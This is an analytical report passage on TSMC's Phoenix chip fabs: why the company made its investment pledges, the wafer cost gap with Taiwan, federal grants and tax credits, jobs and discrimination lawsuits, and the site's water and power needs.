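The March 2025 pledge fits the political explanation best. Trump singled out Taiwan when he threatened chip tariffs in late January, and Wei stood beside him to announce the $100 billion investment about five weeks later. Demand for AI chips had already been rising for two years, so it doesn't explain why TSMC more than doubled its pledge that month. The company could have planned some of the expansion earlier and saved the announcement for a useful moment, but the timing would still be political.

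The evidence on the July 2026 pledge is more mixed. Wei made it on an ordinary earnings call, together with a higher sales forecast and a larger capital budget, as one would expect if demand were the reason. But it came six months after the deal, while Taiwan was negotiating over quotas that depend on planned capacity. The administration clearly knew about the pledge in advance, though this doesn't prove that officials caused the investment. Trump had spoken about the expansion two weeks earlier, and the U.S. Department of Commerce had posted its own announcement by about 4:30 a.m. in Washington, less than three hours after TSMC's call began.

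TSMC was also close to buying the land for its South Campus by October 2025, before the deal. This is evidence against the Commerce Department's claim that the deal produced the July investment. It is weaker evidence against a political motive in general, because the tariff threats and trade negotiations were already under way in 2025.

Customer demand seems to shape what TSMC builds more than what it pledges. TSMC brought forward production at the second fab because American customers wanted chips sooner, and the $20 billion its board authorised in May 2026 was for plants it had already announced. TSMC also plans 13 more plants in Taiwan, compared with five or six abroad. This suggests that demand is strong, because a company expanding mainly to satisfy Trump would have no reason to build so much at home.

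In a May 2025 letter to the Commerce Department, TSMC argued that tariffs on chips could make electronics more expensive, reduce demand and put its Arizona schedule at risk. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is sound, because a tariff high enough to force TSMC to move production could also reduce the sales that pay for the new fabs.

Pressure from Washington doesn't always persuade chipmakers to build in the United States. Solidigm, a subsidiary of the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix, scrapped a plan to spend about $45 billion on two memory plants in New York, even though SK Hynix faced the same kind of pressure as TSMC. SK Hynix had expected sales from its plant in Dalian, China, to help pay for the New York plants, but it had not obtained US approval to send more American chipmaking equipment to Dalian, Lee reports. SK Hynix is still building a plant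 in Indiana to package memory for AI processors, where demand is strongest. It now expects mass production there in the second half of 2029.

Outside analysts have said more about what the pledges achieve than about why TSMC made them. US scholars told Taiwan's Central News Agency in July that the new investment would help Taiwan manage its relations with the Trump administration. Riley Walters of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, said in May that the United States was carrying out its part of the January deal and expected Taiwan to do the same. Raymond Greene, who heads the American Institute in Taiwan, represents the US government and so is not an independent judge. He called the July pledge a sign of confidence in US–Taiwan relations, according to Focus Taiwan's *AIT welcomes TSMC's additional US$100 billion U.S. investment pledge* (2026).

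Cheng quoted Wei as saying that Taiwanese companies aren't afraid of competition in the United States but must be treated fairly there, according to 中央社. The quote is second-hand, and Cheng was defending her own negotiations, but it suggests that Wei cares about trade terms as well as customers' orders.

Demand probably explains most of the increase in what TSMC builds worldwide, while US policy explains much of the decision to build in Arizona and the timing of the March 2025 and July 2026 pledges. The two causes can't be fully separated, because tariffs also affect where customers want their chips made. Without the tariff threats, TSMC would probably still have finished its first three fabs, which already had federal support, and might have added more for customers who wanted a source outside Taiwan, but it seems much less likely that it would have planned 12 plants.

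If AI demand fell and customers cut their orders while the tariff threat remained, TSMC would probably build more slowly but keep its pledge, which it still puts at $265 billion. The pledge has no deadline, and cancelling it would risk a tariff.

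## What Arizona production costs and who pays

A wafer made in Phoenix costs TSMC more than the same wafer made in Taiwan. Published estimates of the gap range from under 10% to several hundred per cent, mainly because they measure different things. US taxpayers cover some of the extra cost, and customers cover some through higher prices. TSMC's shareholders bear the rest through a lower gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs.

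### Where the money in a wafer goes

Most of the cost of an advanced wafer is depreciation. TSMC spreads the price of its machines and buildings over their expected lives, usually five years for chipmaking tools and up to 20 for buildings, and assigns a share to every wafer. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that models chip costs, estimated in 2025 that equipment makes up well over two-thirds of the cost of a wafer. It put labour at less than 2%, because advanced fabs are heavily automated. TSMC buys its tools from the same few suppliers wherever it builds, so the largest cost is almost the same in Arizona as in Taiwan.

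In January 2023 Wendell Huang told investors that the building and facilities of a US fab could cost four to five times as much as in Taiwan. He gave labour, permits, safety rules and inflation as reasons.

An invented example shows how much this adds to the cost of a wafer. Suppose a fab processes 25,000 wafers a month, or 300,000 a year, and its tools cost $9 billion in either place. The building and facilities cost $1.2 billion in Taiwan and 4.5 times as much, $5.4 billion, in Arizona. Spread over five years, the tools cost $6,000 per wafer. Spread over 20 years, the building and facilities cost $200 per wafer in Taiwan and $900 in Arizona. The other figures below are round assumptions that roughly fit TechInsights' proportions, with US labour at three times the Taiwanese cost and materials and overheads 20% more expensive.

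| Cost per wafer | Taiwan | Arizona | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depreciation of tools | $6,000 | $6,000 | $0 |
| Depreciation of buildings and facilities | $200 | $900 | $700 |
| Labour | $150 | $450 | $300 |
| Materials | $1,500 | $1,800 | $300 |
| Power, maintenance and other overheads | $1,150 | $1,380 | $230 |
| Total | $9,000 | $10,530 | $1,530 |

In this example, the building costs 350% more in Arizona, the complete fab with its tools costs 41% more, and the wafer costs 17% more, so "the cost gap" could mean any of the three.

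The 17% gap is based on the building and everything in it lasting 20 years. Gas, water and cleanroom systems wear out sooner than concrete. If the average life were 10 years, the gap would be 24%.

How full the fab is affects the cost per wafer even more. If the Arizona fab processed only 80% as many wafers, depreciation would rise from $6,900 to $8,625 per wafer. That $1,725 increase is more than the original gap between Arizona and Taiwan. An Arizona wafer would then cost 36% more than one from a full fab in Taiwan. TSMC's costs per wafer in Arizona will therefore be highest just after each fab opens, while it is still adding capacity.

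### What the published estimates measure

Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, said in 2022 that making chips in the United States cost about 50% more than in Taiwan. He was drawing on TSMC's experience with a fab in Washington state that opened in the 1990s. That fab is much smaller than the Phoenix plants and uses older technology, so labour probably makes up more of its costs.

In *Government Incentives and US Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2020), Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association used a broader measure, the cost of building and running a new fab for 10 years. They estimated that this would be about 30% higher in the United States than in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore. They attributed 40–70% of the gap to government incentives. The association, which represents US chip companies, was lobbying for US subsidies at the time, and this finding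 suited its case.

More recent estimates are lower. TechInsights calculated in 2025 that processing a wafer in Arizona cost TSMC less than 10% more than in Taiwan. AMD's Lisa Su said in July 2025 that chips from Arizona would cost AMD between 5% and 20% more.

| Estimate | What it measures | Extra cost in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Wendell Huang, 2023 | Construction of the building and facilities | 300–400% |
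| Morris Chang, 2022 | Making chips, judging from an older US fab | About 50% |
| Boston Consulting Group and the association, 2020 | Building and running a fab for 10 years, including incentives | About 30% |
| TechInsights, 2025 | Processing a wafer | Under 10% |
| Lisa Su, 2025 | What a customer pays for chips | 5–20% |

For a full fab with a trained workforce, the best estimate of the cost gap seems to be 10–20% per wafer. Su's range is the only one in the table from a customer of the Phoenix fab, but it measures the difference in price, which TSMC could set higher or lower than the difference in cost.

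None of these figures is for a finished AI processor. More expensive wafers from Phoenix raise a processor's total cost by a smaller percentage than they raise the wafer cost, because much of the total is memory and packaging, which so far come from Asia wherever the wafers are made.

### How much the overseas fabs reduce TSMC's margin

TSMC tells investors how much it expects its new fabs abroad to lower its gross margin. In October 2025 it forecast a reduction of 1–2 percentage points for that year, according to Taiwan News. In July 2026 it forecast a reduction of 2–3 points in the early stages of the expansion and 3–4 points later.

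By October 2026 the effect was smaller than TSMC had expected. Wendell Huang said TSMC's larger scale and cost improvements would keep it to nearly 2 points for the whole of 2026, according to the transcript published by 华尔街见闻. But he still expected 3–4 points over the next several years.

TSMC had revenue of $46.72 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and forecast $52.3–54.3 billion for the fourth, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. At the third-quarter level, one percentage point of margin is worth about $467 million.

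| Revenue | One point of margin | Two points | Three to four points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026: $46.7 billion | $0.47 billion | $0.93 billion | $1.4–1.9 billion |
| Whole of 2026, forecast: about $176 billion | $1.8 billion | $3.5 billion | $5.3–7.0 billion |
| Four quarters at the fourth-quarter forecast: about $213 billion | $2.1 billion | $4.3 billion | $6.4–8.5 billion |

TSMC's forecast covers all its new fabs abroad, including those in Japan and Germany, so these amounts are upper limits for Arizona.

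The forecast could suggest that the fabs will become less efficient as they age, but that isn't what TSMC expects. The reduction in the group's margin is

D = w × (M₁ − M₂),

where w is the share of revenue that comes from the new overseas fabs, M₁ is the gross margin on the rest of the business, and M₂ is the margin at those fabs. TSMC doesn't publish w. If it were 10%, a reduction of 2 points would mean that the overseas margin was 20 points lower than the margin elsewhere, or about 48% compared with 68%. If w later doubled and the difference narrowed to 17.5 points, the reduction would still grow to 3.5 points.

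Wendell Huang gave a similar explanation in October, saying that more US fabs will be starting up at once. Start-up is expensive in Taiwan too. In July, TSMC expected the rapid increase in N2 production, all of it in Taiwan, to lower its margin by 3–4 percentage points in the second half of 2026. It expects the same reduction from all its new overseas fabs in the coming years.

TSMC can easily afford this. Its gross margin rose from 59.5% in the third quarter of 2025 to 66.4% a year later, even as its overseas fabs expanded. When it announced its third Arizona fab in April 2024, its long-term target was only "53% and higher". A four-point drop from the current margin would still leave it well above that target.

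### TSMC Arizona's profits

The Arizona subsidiary lost about NT$14 billion in 2024, when it had many costs and almost nothing to sell. It became profitable in 2025, but Taiwan News reported that profit fell from NT$4.2 billion in the second quarter to NT$41 million ($1.3 million) in the third. Institutional investors blamed the cost of preparing the second fab. The technology journalist Tim Culpan later reported that a power failure at the site's gas supplier had also contributed by stopping production and ruining thousands of wafers.

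Profits were much higher in 2026. The subsidiary earned NT$18.81 billion in the first quarter, according to New Kerala's *TSMC's Japan unit fab swings to profit in Q1* (2026), and NT$17.26 billion in the second, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Arizona Profit Soars 663% YoY in 1H26* (2026). The half-year total was about $1.1 billion, which TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Overseas Plants in US and Japan Report H1 Profits* puts at about 2.4% of TSMC's net profit.

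A profitable subsidiary can still lower the group's margin if its own margin is below the average. The subsidiary's profit also depends partly on the prices TSMC's companies charge each other for wafers, so it is an imperfect measure of the fab's efficiency.

TSMC counted only about NT$31.5 billion of the subsidiary's NT$36.1 billion half-year profit as its own investment income. TrendForce doesn't explain the difference, but TSMC probably left out profit on wafers it had not yet sold to outside customers.

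Cash subsidies don't seem to explain the recent profits. New Kerala reports that government subsidies fell 98.56% from a year earlier in the first quarter of 2026, when Arizona's profit jumped. But subsidies from earlier years could still be raising profits, because a company that subtracts them from the cost of its tools records less depreciation later.

Depreciation will probably reduce Arizona's profits at first. Profit fell 8.2% between the first and second quarters of 2026, and analysts cited by TrendForce expect more pressure as TSMC builds further fabs. TSMC starts to depreciate a tool when it is ready for use, so it will begin depreciating much of the second fab's cost around the time production starts there in the third quarter of 2027.

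TSMC's older fabs in China show how profitable a fab can be once most of its depreciation is over. The Nanjing and Shanghai sites together made about NT$39.2 billion in 2025, far more than Arizona, with technology that was new a decade or more ago (TrendForce's *TSMC's 2025 Overseas Split* (2026)). The first Phoenix fab will reach that stage around 2030 if TSMC writes off its tools over five years, and its reported cost per wafer will then be much lower.

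### The federal grant and its conditions

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 gave the Commerce Department money for grants to chipmakers that build in the United States. In April 2024 the department proposed up to $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans for TSMC Arizona. It finalized the award that November, and TSMC received the first $1.5 billion by year's end.

The grant covers about 10% of the $65 billion TSMC planned to spend on its first three fabs, and 2.5% of the $265 billion it now plans to invest. Nobody has announced an additional grant for the later pledges. At a Senate hearing in June 2025, Lutnick presented this as a success for the Trump administration, since TSMC had added $100 billion to its plans for the same amount of public money.

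The loans are worth much less to TSMC than the grant, because it would have to repay them. If the government charged one percentage point less than private lenders, borrowing the full $5 billion would save TSMC $50 million a year. TSMC held cash and securities worth about $126 billion at the end of September 2026, so it has little need for the loans.

A company that accepts a grant also cannot significantly expand advanced chip production in China for 10 years, and the government can take back the grant if it does. TSMC agreed not to buy back its shares for five years, with some exceptions, which is a minor constraint because it rarely buys them back.

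TSMC also agreed to share unexpectedly high profits from the project with the government. Under the programme's general rules, a company's payments can't exceed 75% of its grant, which would be $4.95 billion for TSMC. The two sides made their forecasts before Arizona's profits rose in 2026, so the government could recover some of the grant. They have not published the profit level at which sharing begins.

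Trump has been more hostile to grants than to other help for chipmakers. In March 2025 he asked Congress to end the CHIPS Act, and in August his administration converted Intel's unpaid grants into a stake of about 10% in the company. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that TSMC executives had discussed returning their subsidies if the government asked for shares. It also reported that the administration had no plans to seek shares in companies increasing their US investments.

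State and city support is much smaller. In 2020 Phoenix agreed to spend up to $205 million on roads, water pipes and sewers for the site. The city owns this infrastructure and other users can benefit from it, so the spending was only partly a subsidy. Arizona also offers a refundable tax credit for new factories, capped at $30 million a year per company. Even if TSMC received the maximum for 10 years, the credits would total less than a twentieth of the federal grant.

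### The chip investment tax credit

A much larger sum could come from the chip investment tax credit in section 48D of the US tax code. The credit was originally 25% of what a company spent on buildings and equipment for a qualifying chip plant. Congress raised it to 35% in July 2025 through the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The higher rate applies to property that a company puts into service after 31 December 2025, according to White & Case's *New law changes IRA Tax Credits*.

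The credit pays 35 cents for each qualifying dollar:

$20 billion × 35% = $7 billion

At the old rate, the company would have earned $5 billion. The $7 billion is more than TSMC's entire CHIPS Act grant, although $20 billion is less than a tenth of the company's pledge.

TSMC can benefit from the tax credit even if it owes little tax. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 26, §48D*, a company can choose to treat the credit as a payment of tax, and the Treasury refunds any amount above what the company owes. TSMC has to pay for a building and its tools first, because it earns the credit for the year in which it puts the property into service.

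TSMC probably received the old 25% rate on most of the first fab, since it began production in late 2024. It should receive 35% on most of the second fab's equipment. That increase is largely a windfall, because TSMC started building the second fab when the rate was 25% and had already committed to finishing it.

Some of TSMC's investment won't qualify for the credit, including land, ordinary offices and running costs. The table below therefore gives the credit on various amounts of qualifying spending. The last row is an upper limit that TSMC won't reach.

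| Qualifying spending | Credit at 25% | Credit at 35% |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $5 billion | $7 billion |
| $65 billion | $16 billion | $23 billion |
| $165 billion | $41 billion | $58 billion |
| $265 billion | $66 billion | $93 billion |

The credit could cancel the cost disadvantage of a fab that runs at full capacity. In the invented example, a 35% credit on Arizona depreciation of $6,900 per wafer is worth $2,415, more than the cost gap of $1,530. However, a US company must subtract the credit from the cost it depreciates for tax purposes, which would later add about $500 per wafer to its taxes at the 21% federal rate. Taiwan also offers a 5% tax credit on advanced chipmaking equipment, worth $300 per wafer. After both adjustments, the wafer costs about $8,600 in Arizona and $8,700 in Taiwan.

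TSMC's margin forecast suggests this example is too favourable to Arizona. The example assumes the fab runs at full capacity, leaves out start-up costs, and spreads the cost of TSMC's local management and engineering over a large output that Phoenix doesn't have yet.

### The deadline at the end of 2026

Under the Treasury's final rules of October 2024, published by Justia (2024), a company can't claim the credit for property if construction begins after 31 December 2026. The 2025 law raised the rate but did not extend the deadline, according to Instead (2026), a tax software company. PolicyRisk's copy of the law still had the same date in May 2026. Some members of Congress have proposed extending the deadline to the end of 2030. Unless Congress has acted since May, chipmakers have a few weeks left to begin construction.

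A company can begin construction for tax purposes in two ways. It can start significant physical work, such as digging foundations or pouring concrete. Design work, permits and land clearing don't count. Alternatively, it can pay or become liable for at least 5% of the project's total cost, which would be $1 billion for a $20 billion fab.

After that, the company must keep working on the project. Under the Treasury's rules, it automatically meets this condition if it puts the property into service within 10 calendar years of the year construction began. A fab begun in December 2026 could therefore open as late as the end of 2036 and still earn the credit. This matters for TSMC, which will probably still be spending its $265 billion in the 2030s.

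TSMC held the groundbreaking ceremony for the fifth fab 27 days before the deadline. The ceremony alone would not meet the deadline, but foundation work during the rest of the month or large enough equipment orders would. No source says that TSMC chose the date because of the credit, and the company had planned the fab since March 2025. Still, the deadline would have given any chipmaker in its position a strong reason to start before the new year.

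TSMC has more in tax credits at stake with the six plants it has apparently not started yet. If they cost $25 billion each, the average for the July pledge, and all of that spending qualified, the credits would total $52.5 billion.

They might not lose all of it if TSMC starts them later. The Treasury's rules allow a company to treat several facilities as a single project when determining whether construction has begun. The factors include common ownership, adjoining land, and shared permits or construction contracts. TSMC Arizona owns the whole site, and TSMC describes the original campus and the South Campus as one. But it bought the land in purchases years apart and has announced the plants in several stages, so tax lawyers could argue either way. TSMC has not said how it will treat them.

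### What customers pay

TSMC doesn't publish a price list, so estimates of the extra charge for Arizona wafers come from customers and press reports. Su's range of 5–20% is the best public estimate. Press reports in 2023 put the premium for N4 wafers at up to 30%. Wei confirmed in October 2026 that TSMC's prices vary with the technology and the place of production, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價*.

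The next table shows what such premiums would add to a single chip if the same wafer cost $20,000 in Taiwan. It uses the earlier examples of a wafer that yields 580 good phone chips or 29 good AI dies, with two dies in each AI processor.

| Premium for Arizona | Extra per wafer | Extra per phone chip | Extra per AI processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1,000 | $1.70 | $70 |
| 20% | $4,000 | $6.90 | $275 |
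| 30% | $6,000 | $10.30 | $415 |

Jensen Huang said in 2024 that a Blackwell processor would cost $30,000–40,000. Even the highest premium in the table would add only a little over 1% to that price, and less if Nvidia also sold partly faulty dies. AI companies that can't get enough processors would hardly notice the increase. It would matter more to makers of cheap phones and home electronics, which have thin margins and can't easily raise prices, but few of them need to buy chips from Arizona.

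TSMC may also be spreading the cost of Arizona over all its customers. It plans to raise prices by up to 10% in 2027, partly because of the cost of new fabs abroad, according to a Nikkei report summarized in TechNews' *傳台積電 2027 年調漲晶圓代工價格！先進、成熟製程最高漲 10%* (2026). *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the basic increase would be 5–10% for advanced nodes, and that customers who want more high-performance chips than they originally ordered would pay another 10–15%.

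These increases would also apply to wafers from Taiwan, so they are not a premium for US production. A 5% increase on all of TSMC's 2026 revenue would bring in $8.8 billion a year, more than the $5.3–7.0 billion that a loss of 3–4 points of margin would cost. TSMC also cited strong demand and more expensive materials and equipment, and would probably have raised its prices without any fabs in Arizona. But if it can sustain such increases, its customers, including those who buy no wafers from Phoenix, will in effect pay for the overseas fabs.

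### The case for and against the subsidy

Supporters of the subsidy argue that the market undervalues a second source of advanced chips. If a war or an earthquake stopped production in Taiwan, the damage would extend well beyond TSMC and its customers, to carmakers, hospitals and the armed forces. No single customer has a reason to pay to protect all the others, so the government has to. They also point out that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and China all subsidise their chip industries, and that the United States lost much of its share of world production while it did not.

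Critics reply that TSMC doesn't need the money. Its net profit in the third quarter of 2026 was NT$763 billion, or about $24 billion, more than three times its CHIPS Act grant. The March 2025 and July 2026 pledges came without new grants. Trump has argued that tariffs persuade companies to build in the United States at no cost to taxpayers. But Americans also pay for tariffs when they buy imported chips, and Trump signed the law that raised the tax credit.

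The public cost of each extra fab depends on how many TSMC would have built without the credit. Suppose the government pays $7 billion in credits for each of three $20 billion fabs. If TSMC would otherwise have built none of them, the public pays $7 billion per extra fab. If it would have built two, the public pays $21 billion for one extra fab, slightly more than the fab itself costs. The credit is especially prone to this problem because it pays the same percentage on every qualifying plant, whether or not the plant needed help.

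The grant seems easier to defend than the higher credit, at least for TSMC. When the company planned its first Phoenix fabs, it had not recently built advanced fabs in the United States and faced construction costs several times those in Taiwan. It also linked the technology of its second fab to the incentives. The government paid the grant for progress on particular fabs, attached conditions, and may get some of the money back.

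AI demand and the threat of tariffs had already given TSMC strong reasons to expand in Arizona by the time Congress raised the credit to 35%. The increase adds $2 billion to the public cost of every $20 billion fab, and TSMC might have built most of its Arizona fabs at the old rate. Intel and smaller chipmakers have weaker profits and may need the extra help, but the law gives every qualifying company the same 35%. A lower rate for very profitable companies would save money, though it would give them a reason to build the next fab elsewhere.

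## Workers, water and power in Phoenix

Supporters of the Phoenix site often cite jobs to defend its subsidies. Published job figures range from 3,500 to more than 100,000, mostly because they cover different people and periods.

| Figure | Who it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3,500 | People TSMC employs in Arizona | Now |
| 12,000–15,000 | Construction workers on TSMC's projects | Now |
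| About 30,000 | Everyone who has helped to build the site | 2021 to now |
| 6,000 | Direct jobs at the first three fabs | Forecast |
| More than 18,000 | Employees on the whole site | Forecast |
| More than 40,000 | Construction jobs | Forecast for the whole building period |
| More than 20,000 | Indirect jobs, for example at suppliers | Forecast |
| More than 100,000 | "Direct jobs", according to the White House | Forecast |

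TSMC reports 3,500 employees. EconoTimes' *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase; Second Fab Targets 2027 3-Nanometer Output* (2026) puts construction jobs at more than 12,000, and Cirrone's *Trump to break ground on massive Arizona chip plant expansion* (2026) puts them at 12,000–15,000. The employees and construction workers are different people working at the same time, so it is reasonable to add them, for a total of roughly 15,500 to 18,500.

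Forecasts of construction jobs can't simply be added together, because they may count different things. If five electricians fill one post in turn for two years each, a forecaster can count one job, five workers or ten job-years. NIST expected more than 20,000 "accumulated" construction jobs for the first three fabs. Two of those fabs are unfinished, but Phoenix's mayor, Kate Gallego, has already thanked about 30,000 construction workers, according to Focal News' *TSMC Breaks Ground on $265B Arizona Expansion* (2026).

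Evertiq reports that TSMC forecasts 40,000 construction jobs. TSMC gave the same figure in March 2025, when the plan was $100 billion smaller, so it is hard to read as a headcount for all 12 plants.

三立新聞網's *張忠謀圓夢！台積亞利桑那5廠動土 黃仁勳也來祝賀* (2026) adds up TSMC's three December job forecasts to get more than 78,000. But many construction jobs will end before the last fabs hire their staff, so the site is unlikely to support that many jobs at once.

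The White House's figure is even less well supported. According to EconoTimes, its release lists 43,000 construction jobs and 18,000 jobs for technicians and engineers. These total 61,000, leaving at least 39,000 unexplained. TSMC's 20,000 indirect jobs would not fill the gap even if they counted as direct.

The best available forecast for permanent employment is 18,000 "on-site employees." TSMC earlier promised 6,000 jobs at three fabs, or 2,000 per fab, which would come to 18,000 if the site eventually has nine. But "on-site employees" could include suppliers' staff, and EconoTimes also reports a lower forecast of just over 10,000 direct jobs after construction.

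### Where the staff come from

TSMC's Phoenix fabs copy processes that already run in Taiwan, so before the first fab opened, the company sent several hundred newly hired American engineers to Taiwan for training, many for a year or more. It also transferred experienced engineers from Taiwan to Phoenix. In August 2024 *The New York Times* reported that about half of the 2,200 employees in Phoenix had come from Taiwan. That share should fall as TSMC hires locally, but each new node will probably need another group of specialists from Taiwan.

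These transfers depend on US visas. The L-1 visa lets a company move a specialist from a foreign office for up to five years, or a manager for up to seven. The E-2 visa covers investors from certain countries, including Taiwan, and employees with essential skills. TSMC can also hire foreign graduates on H-1B visas, but these have a yearly limit, and in September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications. The fee doesn't apply to L-1 or E-2 visas, so it is a smaller problem for TSMC than for companies that recruit mainly from outside.

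Technicians, who run and maintain the tools, are easier to find locally. TSMC doesn't require a degree and offers them free training. Local community colleges have taught a 10-day introductory course, and state, regional and federal partners have launched training initiatives such as Future48, according to the Arizona Commerce Authority. The federal award includes $65 million for the workforce. Arizona State University, which has one of the country's largest engineering programmes, supplies many of the engineers.

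TSMC would need to add 14,500 people to reach a workforce of 18,000. Doing so by 2036 would require adding about 1,450 a year, compared with an average of roughly 600 since 2021. The Phoenix area has more than 140,000 jobs in occupations relevant to semiconductors, according to the Greater Phoenix Economic Council. TSMC's 18,000 workers would equal about an eighth of that total, and Intel and Amkor recruit from the same pool.

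### Disputes over labour, safety and discrimination

In 2023 TSMC wanted to bring in about 500 specialists from Taiwan to help install tools in the first fab. The Arizona Building and Construction Trades Council, an alliance of construction unions, asked members of Congress to block the workers' visas. The unions accused TSMC of using a supposed skills shortage as an excuse to hire cheaper foreign labour. TSMC replied that the specialists would stay temporarily and would not replace local workers.

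The two sides reached an agreement that December. TSMC promised to focus on local hiring and work with the unions on training and safety, but it kept the right to bring in foreign workers with specialised experience. Relations seem to have improved since then. Gallego said 4,000 union tradespeople were working on the site in December 2026, which would be about a third of the construction workforce or slightly less.

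Some workers also complained of unsafe conditions during construction of the first fab, and TSMC defended its safety record. In May 2024 a waste-truck driver died at the site after pressure built up in his equipment. TSMC said none of its employees or construction workers had reported injuries from the accident.

Other critics objected to the terms of TSMC's federal grant. CHIPS Communities United, a coalition that includes unions and environmental groups, criticized the lack of transparency about the number and quality of the jobs, according to the Sierra Club's *Community and Labor Groups React to CHIPS Act Contract with TSMC* (2024). A NIST summary partly supports this complaint. It lists commitments on apprenticeships, worker safety and child care, but much of it describes what TSMC "has planned" and gives no targets.

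Two lawsuits accuse TSMC of discrimination. Deborah Howington, a recruiter who joined the company in 2023, filed the first in August 2024. She and 12 others refiled it as a class action that November, alleging an "intentional pattern and practice" of discrimination against people who are not East Asian or of Taiwanese or Chinese origin, according to the Taipei Times (2024). In April 2025 they asked the court to add 15 plaintiffs from Arizona, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. The case later grew to more than 30 plaintiffs and came to include allegations of harassment and unsafe conditions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chipmaking giant TSMC hit with class-action lawsuit in the U.S.*

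TSMC declined to comment on the litigation, but said it hires and promotes people without regard to race, nationality or sex. The large number of Taiwanese staff doesn't prove discrimination, since a company starting up a process copied from another plant has a legitimate reason to transfer people who know it. But the need for transfers doesn't explain the treatment that local hires complained about.

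Yi-Nung Yeh, a former software engineer at TSMC's older fab in Washington state, filed the other lawsuit in April 2026. She alleges discrimination against women in hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal across TSMC's US operations, according to HRD's *TSMC faces class action alleging systemic gender discrimination across US*. She also says human resources called her "too sensitive" and closed its investigation in five days. Neither case seems to have produced a judgment or settlement by early December 2026.

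### Water

A fab rinses its wafers repeatedly with ultrapure water to remove particles that could cause defects. It also needs water for cooling and for the scrubbers that clean its exhaust air. TSMC says its first Phoenix fab uses 4.75 million gallons (about 18 million litres) of water a day, according to AZBEX, an Arizona construction newsletter. This is the only figure for a fab that is already running, and TSMC has not published meter readings.

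The fab recycles about 65% of its municipal water (Hupka, 2025, *TSMC Building Water Reclamation Plant to Reduce Draw On Municipal Supply*). But the recycled water is not yet pure enough for wafers. TSMC uses it in chillers and scrubbers and sends other treated wastewater back to the city's system, according to ORION Investment Real Estate's *Managing Arizona's most precious resource*.

In August 2025 TSMC began building a 15-acre reclamation plant that will purify wastewater enough to reuse on wafers. The plant is due to open in 2028 and will recycle about 85% of the wastewater at first, with a goal of 90%. It will serve the first two fabs, and TSMC plans to enlarge it for later ones, according to In Business Magazine's *TSMC Breaks Ground on 'Near-Zero' Discharge Water Plant to Back Fabs*. The second fab should start production in 2027, so it will probably run for some months without the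 plant.

Forecasts for the first three fabs are 16.4 million gallons a day, in Axios' *TSMC building water reclamation plant for Phoenix facilities* (2025), and 17.2 million, in Real Estate Daily News. The amount TSMC needs from the city is

N = G × (1 − r),

where G is total use and r is the share recycled. The table below uses the lower forecast and assumes that all the figures give total use before recycling. For nine fabs, it assumes the same average use per fab as for the first three.

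| Fabs | Total use, million gallons a day | From the city at 65% recycling | At 85% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fab, company figure | 4.75 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| First three, forecast | 16.4 | 5.7 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Nine, extrapolated | 49 | 17 | 7.4 | 4.9 |

The 4.75 million gallons could instead be what the first fab takes from the city after recycling. In that case, the fab uses almost 14 million gallons in total and would still need 1.4 million from the city if it recycled 90%. This reading is less likely because the forecasts for three fabs average only about 5.5 million gallons per fab.

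Phoenix delivers a little under 300 million gallons of water a day. Nine fabs would need about 6% of that at today's recycling rate, but less than 2% at a 90% rate. The city could probably supply either amount in a normal year, so the greater risk is a shrinking supply. Arizona faces a cut of almost 30% in its share of the Colorado River, according to 凤凰网's *耗水大户台积电没人骂，用水更少的AI数据中心为何惹毛美国人？* (2026), a Chinese account of an article in The Verge. Phoenix gets roughly 40% of its water from the Colorado and most of the rest from the Salt and Verde rivers.

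Farming uses about 70% of Arizona's water, so the state could save water there before restricting a $265 billion project. A city official told Fortune (2024) that Phoenix could handle more projects, but that water was "not infinite".

### Electricity

Arizona Public Service (APS), the local utility, expected the first phase of the site to need about 200 megawatts, according to the Arizona Technology Council. In *The Success of US Chip Manufacturing Hinges on Our Electric Grid*, Heins cites an APS forecast of 1,200 megawatts for the six fabs then planned. APS has not published the site's actual consumption.

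APS compared the 200 megawatts to the demand of nearly 30,000 homes. That works out at almost 7 kilowatts per home, roughly what an Arizona house might draw on a very hot afternoon. A house uses much less on average, while a fab runs day and night. To qualify for the rate plan APS chose for TSMC, a customer's average demand must be at least 92% of its peak. At that level, the first phase would use

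200 MW × 0.92 × 8,760 hours ≈ 1.6 million megawatt-hours a year,

which is enough for about 125,000 average Arizona homes. In Business Magazine's *Arizona's Semiconductor Boom Sparks Environmental Concerns* compares the Phoenix plant to 300,000 homes. If that figure is also for a full year, it would correspond to two or three fabs of this size.

At 200 megawatts each, nine fabs would need 1,800 megawatts, plus whatever the packaging plants use. Newer fabs could need more because they have more extreme ultraviolet machines, which use a lot of power. APS's record peak demand is roughly 8,500 megawatts, so the complete site could raise that by about a fifth.

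APS can draw power from the Palo Verde nuclear plant west of Phoenix, gas plants, solar power and batteries. It plans to add a gas-fired plant of up to 2,000 megawatts near Gila Bend, with the first units due around 2030. APS said early on that six fabs might require an additional substation. The expansion since then will probably require more local equipment, but neither APS nor TSMC has published a supply plan for all 12 plants.

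TSMC will have to compete for electricity with large data centres planned around Phoenix. Project Blue, a 600-megawatt data centre planned near Tucson, which has a different utility, would need as much electricity as three fabs. After protests, its developer switched to a closed cooling system and now plans to pump 31 million gallons of groundwater a year, about what TSMC's first fab uses in a week. Such designs save water but generally use more electricity (Axios, 2026).

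### What is most likely to slow construction

Permits have already caused a delay. In Business Magazine's *TSMC to Scale Up to a GIGAFAB Cluster in Arizona* reported that in 2025 TSMC made the start of new construction depend on getting permits. In January 2026 the company was still waiting for permits for the fourth fab. Air pollution is a particular difficulty. The Phoenix area fails the federal ozone standard, so large new sources of pollution generally have to offset their emissions with cuts elsewhere.

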